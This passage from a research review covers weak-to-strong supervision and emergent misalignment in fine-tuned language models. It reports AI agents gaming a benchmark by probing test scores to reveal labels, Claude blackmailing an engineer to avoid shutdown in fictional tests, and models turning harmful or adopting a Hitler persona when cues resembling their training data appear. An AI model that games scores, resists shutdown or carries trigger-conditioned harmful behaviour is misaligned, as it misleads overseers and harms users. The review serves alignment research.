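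The proof requires that one direction stand out in the pretraining data and lie close to the intended concept, that the supervisor's bias be small compared with μ, and that the training steps be small. For three example functions, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the intended direction, although simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another, saved at different stages of pretraining. Each snapshot was trained on a smaller model's labels to choose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. The earliest snapshots, including about the first 15 of the Pythia model, did not outperform the smaller model. Later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off. The snapshots that did best were also those in which a linear probe trained on the task was most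 accurate. This is partly expected, because each student was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen snapshot.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), pretraining has found a small space of s dimensions that contains the intended direction, but it hasn't found the direction itself. The number of weak labels needed then grows roughly as s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without knowledge of the small space, the number of labels any method needs would grow at least in proportion to d, which gives about 10,000 here.

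This saving assumes that the student generates its own examples and that nearly all of them lie in the small space. It also requires a good supervisor, with an error of at most about 1/√s, or 0.1 here. Awano and Suzuki explain how a student can learn from few labels, but they don't guarantee that its error will be smaller than its supervisor's. They also prove that the student keeps what it has learned about other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning can erase features that resemble the new one.

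### Random errors and consistent errors

Random mistakes make labels less informative without favouring any particular wrong concept. If each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability e, the average advantage of the intended concept over a rival is multiplied by 1 − 2e, as it was for the two heads that classified birds. Making up for this takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or roughly six times as many when e is 30%.

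Consistent mistakes, unlike random ones, define a rival concept, "what the supervisor would say". Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on science questions. They first trained weak supervisors on only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate them perfectly. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisors. They then took correct labels and flipped random ones until the error rate matched the supervisors'. A student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels.

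In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now fit every label by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

Ordinary students also imitated some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. Larger students shared fewer of these errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may easily imitate human mistakes because they will have read enormous amounts of human text, whereas the students in these experiments had never learned to predict what small language models say.

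Training on more weak labels can even make the student worse. With unlimited data, a student that only fits the labels should copy its supervisor, which gives a PGR of zero. In reward modelling, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the training data was over. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. According to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), many newer methods still have this weakness, because they train the student towards the weak model or something derived from it.

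### Supervisors with a spurious feature

Weak supervision is also less effective when the student's examples differ from those the supervisor was trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student can then do worse than its supervisor.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a difference of this kind in data such as Waterbirds, where a minority of examples contradict the spurious feature. Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's labelled training data, and b its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student. The main theorem concerns a simplified model in which both networks can express the intended concept. If a = b, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If a and b differ, the student may never beat its supervisor,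 however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink as (a − b)² grows.

The calculation is simplest when the two networks represent the spurious feature in unrelated ways. Let t be the minority's share of the test data. With plenty of weak labels, the errors are proportional to

- p + m(t − a)² for the supervisor;
- 1 + m(b − a)² for the student.

Here m measures how far apart the supervisor's representation places the two groups, and p, which is at least 2, is one more than the number of dimensions it uses for them. If p = 2, m = 20, a = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2.2. A student whose unlabelled data has the same mix, b = 0.4, has an error of 1. If only a tenth of the student's data belongs to the minority, its error is 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's.

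The supervisor's noisy estimates are most reliable for the mix of groups it trained on, much as a line fitted to scattered points is most reliable near their average. The student learns from the supervisor's average behaviour on the student's own data, so it picks up more of the noise when that data has a different mix of groups.

The researchers then tested pairs of pretrained image networks on Waterbirds and three other image datasets with spurious features. More balanced unlabelled data made the students more accurate when their supervisor had trained on balanced data, but less accurate when it had trained on the original, lopsided data. The second result is the opposite of what happened with Diversify and Disambiguate, which needed birds on mismatched backgrounds. People labelled those birds correctly in that experiment, whereas a biased supervisor is most likely to mislabel them.

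Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. After the usual training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on the weak labels for those examples. They replace the standard penalty, −ln p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the probability the student gives to the weak label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the standard penalty is 4.6, but with q = 0.5 the new one is 1.8. The new penalty therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels to which it gives a very low probability.

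The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of data and networks, without anyone labelling the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% relative to its previous value. But with a biased supervisor, the remedy works partly by dropping examples from the minority, which limits the damage from wrong labels on those examples without correcting the labels.

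### How to divide a budget between weak and correct labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked when correct labels are worth paying for. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. The student, Llama-3 8B, was about sixteen times larger and trained first on the weak labels, then on the correct ones.

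Averaged over five language tasks, the best use of the money depended on the budget:

- up to $64, weak labels only;
- from $256 to $512, a mixture;
- from $1,024, correct labels only.

The table gives their results for three of the tasks, with the share of weak labels in the best mixture.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
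| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $1,025, 30% of the labels are still weak, but they account for only about 4% of the spending, so the two sets of results are nearly the same. A $257 budget buys about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with the money split almost evenly between the two kinds.

The weak model's mistakes are partly consistent, so after the student has learned what it can from the weak labels, more of them add little, and it becomes worth paying ten times as much for a correct one. If the mistakes were random, the size of the budget would hardly affect which labels to buy. A label with a 30% chance of a random error is worth about a sixth of a correct one, so at a tenth of the price it would always be the better buy. Correct labels would be better value only if the weak ones were less than about 66% accurate.

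The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels that trained the weak model. That is reasonable if the weak model stands in for a cheap human labeller, but it means the experiment doesn't show how to reach 70% accuracy from scratch with $65 worth of labels.

It made little difference which examples received correct labels. When Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the examples on which the student was least certain, accuracy at $257 rose from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and at higher budgets it didn't rise. Putting two labelled examples in every prompt helped more, raising accuracy by as much as five percentage points. The quality of the labels in the prompt hardly mattered, which suggests that those examples mainly indicated what kind of task the student was doing.

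Burns and colleagues also combined weak and correct labels by first training the student on weak labels, then training a linear probe on its activations with correct labels. These probes averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for probes on the original student and 82% for fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the intended concept easier to read from the student's activations, much as networks that relied on the background had still learned to recognise birds.

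### Ten labels for a task the model already knows

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that the company's fine-tuning service accepted.

Ten yes-or-no labels carry at most ten bits, far too little to teach law or chemistry. GPT-4o-mini had already learned the material and how to answer questions, so the labels only had to specify the task. Researchers call this *elicitation*. Mallen and Belrose note that most such tasks are well represented in pretraining text, and that this may make elicitation look easier than it would be for less familiar knowledge.

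The 92% also doesn't show that ten labels are enough to distinguish the intended concept from close rivals. A model that gave the answers the examiners believe, like the human simulator in the vault example, would score at least as well as one that gave the true answers.

### Filtering the weak labels

Correct labels from one task can help identify which of a weak model's labels to trust on another. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether the model's answer was right. They trained the network on MMLU, using its correct answers, then applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained the strong model only on the weak labels that the network rated most likely to be right.

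Across eight pairs of supervisor and student, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training on correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two. One supervisor was right 43.1% of the time, and a student from the same family reached 69.3% when trained on its unfiltered labels, 73.7% on its filtered labels and 73.8% on correct labels.

That student had scored 65.1% before it received any labels, already far above its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the student's starting score. By their measure, training on the unfiltered labels achieved 48% of the possible improvement. The PGR formula gives 85% because it also counts the student's original lead as improvement, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

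The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also detects only mistakes that leave similar traces in the activations on both tasks. If the supervisor made a systematic error that never came up in MMLU, the filter might accept the resulting wrong labels.

Some of what a student learns from a weaker model carries over to other subjects. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned from a smaller mathematics expert, using only mathematics problems. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the expert's own 51.8%. Its score on an instruction-following test rose only from 26.3% to 27.0%.

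### Methods found by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, that searched for better training methods. Each method used a small Qwen model's labels to train a larger one to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

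One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, closely follows the theory above. It uses CCS to find, without labels, a direction that may represent which reply is better, then chooses the orientation that agrees with most of the weak labels. Training gives very little weight to examples on which the probe and the weak label disagree. Finally, the method adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and don't depend on which reply comes first.

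Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the student's prediction using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but a label that is right 70% of the time favours B. The odds for A are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, which is a probability of about 63%, so the method picks A despite the label.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the methods carried over to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, about twice what the human-tuned methods scored on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's own judgements, which were much weaker on code.

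When Wen and colleagues applied the method based on Bayes' rule to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they gained only half a point, which is within the noise. They found that the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and they suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

The agents also had more information than the weak labels contained. They could submit predictions for the test examples as often as they liked and see the score. Some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label for that example. Others ignored the weak labels, for instance by running the computer code to see whether it worked. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught doing this. But even without cheating, choosing the method with the best score uses the correct labels behind that score,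 so counting only the training labels underestimates how much correct information went into the result. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents had developed the methods on chat replies, although the researchers still adjusted some settings for each new task.

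## Fine-tuning data that teach a language model more than one lesson

Ten labels were enough to show GPT-4o-mini which task to do, but examples can fit two different tasks. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studied such cases with AmbiBench, a set of six simple sorting tasks in three pairs. Suppose a prompt labels "The researcher is in the museum" X and "The bear is in the meadow" Y. The rule could be about people or about indoor places, and the two rules give different labels to "The bear is in the museum".

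In the first experiment, people and language models saw two examples that fitted both rules, an instruction, and a new sentence to label. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models were right about half the time. The exception was a task about negation, where people got every answer right, so their prior happened to match the intended rule. When the instruction named the category, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close. Large models without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it, so the instruction resolved the ambiguity only for learners that could act on it.

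More examples can also resolve the ambiguity. In the second experiment, people and models labelled up to 20 sentences and saw the correct answer after each. An ideal learner starts with four possibilities, because either feature may matter and either letter may go with it. The first label narrows these to two. If the features are independent and their values equally likely, each further random sentence has a 50% chance of distinguishing the remaining two, so the probability that the task is still ambiguous after n labels is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6% for five. The best model did significantly better than people, who may have been tired or distracted, but fell well short of the ideal learner.

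The researchers then took a large model that had not been trained on human feedback and fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. It matched the best model on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. Each prompt contained 4 to 20 labelled sentences, so teaching the model to learn from a few labels took roughly 3,300 labels in all.

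### Insecure code and harm in general

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were harmful, but only 6% of those to 48 questions chosen before the experiment. Another language model judged the answers and counted a harmful one only if it was coherent.

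The 6,000 fine-tuning examples fit two lessons, "write insecure code here" and "be harmful in general", because every request is for code. In a control experiment, the answers contained the same code, but users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. The harmful answers on other subjects largely disappeared. The rule "do what the user asks" explains the insecure code in these examples, and the model already followed that rule, so training put little pressure on it to become harmful.

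Most of the models' answers remained harmless, so "harmful in general" simplifies what they learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways.

Not every model reacts as GPT-4o did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Training on openly bad advice can affect smaller models more strongly than training on insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that about 24% of answers from Qwen models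 were harmful after one kind of training on bad medical advice, compared with at most about 5% after training on insecure code.

### Why the general reading is easier to learn

A model has to learn a condition as well as a behaviour to be harmful only when someone asks for code. Being harmful in general requires no condition, and the model may already have learned the behaviour during pretraining.

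Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits activations into components, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Of 2.1 million components, they picked out ten that strongly controlled the harmful answers. The one with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less harmful.

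Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training error by making insecure code more likely, but the same character also gives bad answers on other subjects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar components in open models to web pages about villains and domination.

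When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers in one subject, the model also became more harmful in others. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer to copy, so the general reading must be easy to specify. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial data, bad behaviour spread further from tasks the model had originally learned well.

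The training method affects which lesson a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt trained a Qwen model on insecure code in two ways. Harmful answers reached 3.4% with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights, but only 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. They suggest that a model trained with low-rank adaptation has less capacity to learn the narrow task and relies on the existing character as a shortcut.

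Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the fine-tuned model learns something closer to "be harmful in situations like these", rather than switching to an evil character. They measured how far test questions lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The farther a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that had only been told to act as an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting bad advice as code, with the same content, also greatly reduced the effect.

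### How many good examples restore normal behaviour

Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become harmful after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code (200 according to a summary in the same paper) reduced harmful answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced them to 0.5%. The health answers contradict the lesson "be harmful in general" but not "write insecure code here", and the model trained on them remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

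The number of examples may be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on bad and good data in *An Emergent Mirage*. The rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for differences in answer length, so some of it may reflect a superficial feature of the data.

Good examples can also fail to rule out another rival concept, "be harmful when the prompt looks like the bad training data". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by adding cues to ordinary questions. In the first three rows of the table, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as text inside Python code. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only.

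| Training data | Model | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users asked for | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

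The good chat answers contradict "be harmful in general", but none of them looks like code, so they fit the conditional rule as well as the intended one. Good answers to ordinary questions written in the style of code would be targeted labels. The last row shows that the original control did not fully remove the problem, at least for GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o, the same cue produced only 0.3% harmful answers.

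The cue can also be a topic. In one experiment, 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

Schreiber and Goldstein stop training earlier instead of adding training examples. In five of the seven runs where open models became harmful, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task before it became harmful, so training could have stopped in between. However, choosing when to stop requires testing the model for general harm, so the method still needs judgements, but for testing instead of training.

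### One sentence in the training prompts

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the training answers unchanged and adds a sentence to the prompts that calls for the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it on mathematics problems with answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after the sentence was removed, but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. To separate the two habits with labels, people would have to write answers that showed one habit without the other.

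The same approach works for models trained on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts reduced harmful answers on other subjects, while the models still wrote insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Drake and Eberstadt measured a drop from 4.75% to zero in a Qwen model.

A simple model shows how the sentence could have this effect. Let z be the model's general tendency to speak Spanish and c the effect of the added sentence, so that the probability of a Spanish answer is

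p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z + c))).

Training on a Spanish answer reduces the loss −ln p, and the slope of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p). If the model would answer in Spanish only 1% of the time without the sentence, training pushes z upwards with a strength of 0.99. If the sentence raises p to 99%, the strength falls to 0.01. Training then hardly changes the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish, because the sentence already makes Spanish likely. The model still learns to write in capitals, since the sentence doesn't make those more likely.

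### Why a sentence can replace many labels

A six-word sentence can carry up to 80 bits, as much information as 80 yes-or-no labels, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences. Most of those sequences are meaningless, but the word "malicious" refers directly to one of the huge number of distinctions a model could draw, whereas labels have to rule out the others gradually.

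The model must already be able to make the distinction and connect it with the words in the prompt. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish at preventing the model from learning to speak Spanish. The same words had no such effect before the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to write in capitals, and the experiment doesn't show why.

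The effect depends on what the sentence says, not just on its length and style. When the fine-tuning data was insecure code, a sentence saying that the model's code often has a subtle error reduced harmful answers, but a closely matched sentence that mentioned code without mentioning errors did not.

*Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applied the method to a spurious feature. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience had high scores and all others had low scores. The researchers trained a Llama model with instructions to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambience, then tested it without the instructions on reviews where the pattern was reversed. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Instructions that named another feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

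Whoever writes the sentence must therefore know what to exclude, though not always in detail. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which prompts containing a secret marker were answered with insecure code. A sentence that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented most of the harm, even though it didn't reveal the marker or identify the examples that contained it.

### When the sentence fails

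An instruction can pick out a concept close to the intended one. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user had solved a mathematics problem correctly and the assistant praised the solution. The data fit both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". Most instructions to praise the user, when given during training, made the model praise less afterwards but did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did reduce this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

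The model may also fail to connect the words with the behaviour. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" worked well to prevent a model from learning rude replies, but asking for one that would "trigger a moderation API" didn't. Testing each sentence on the original model first may help catch such failures. Sentences that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were generally better at preventing the model from learning it, with a correlation of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. But this check can miss useful sentences. None of the sentences made one Qwen model cheat on coding problems before training, yet several reduced how much it learned to cheat.

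Even when the sentence in the prompt works, it leaves the model with a conditional rule. Every bad example comes with the sentence, so the data also fit the rule "be harmful when the prompt contains something like this", and they don't show how similar the prompt has to be. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave harmful answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

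One fine-tuning dataset mixed 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life with 3,000 ordinary ones. Models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt had the same unusual formatting as the 90 answers. Adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly always prevented this when later prompts left the sentence out, but putting it back brought the rate close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behaviour in many cases. The models had apparently connected the behaviour with some of the sentence's words rather than its meaning.

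The effect was weaker when the model was trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, the original sentence triggered harmful answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written its own training answers, and 21.6% of the time when another model had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written its own, sentences with a similar form or the opposite meaning triggered no harmful answers.

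### Removing a concept during training

Instead of describing the unwanted concept, people can find it in the model's activations. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, first uses interpretability tools to list candidate directions. People decide which directions represent unwanted concepts, and the method removes these during training. If h is the list of activations and v is an unwanted direction of length 1, it replaces h with

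h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Then h′ · v = 0, so training can't reduce the error by making h larger in that direction. After training, the model runs without this restriction. Drake and Eberstadt report that when models were trained on insecure code, the method reduced harmful answers about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. People judge directions instead of examples, but they have to do so again for each model and need access to its activations.

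Removing directions from a model can remove too much. Nadaf identified a set of directions in a Qwen model before any harmful training and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either, so the method did not separate the narrow behaviour from the harmful answers. The method can also remove too little. In an experiment on other kinds of narrow training, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that removing five directions only modestly reduced the resulting biases.

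Drake and Eberstadt tried a related method, pushing a model away from the harmful direction while training it on bad medical advice, and harmful answers rose from about 24% to 50%. They suggest that blocking a direction helps when the direction is a shortcut for learning a hidden flaw, such as insecure code, but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful.

### Training on the reasons for a rule

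Examples of good behaviour can be as ambiguous as examples of bad behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model used unethical means in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

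Refusing in these dilemmas fits both "refuse in situations like these" and "act on these principles". Answers that give reasons favour the second reading, much as instructions that name the category favour one reading in AmbiBench. To produce such answers, the researchers gave Claude instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for human decisions, then deleted those instructions before training. This is almost the reverse of inoculation, because the model has to learn the behaviour without a sentence that explains it. Training on good answers worked even better when the prompts told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals.

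The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas similar to the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

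Claude drafted these conversations, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%. People didn't write or label the conversations one by one. Their guidance came mainly through the constitution and the instructions for writing the data, so a count of human labels would leave out most of it. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect this training to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.
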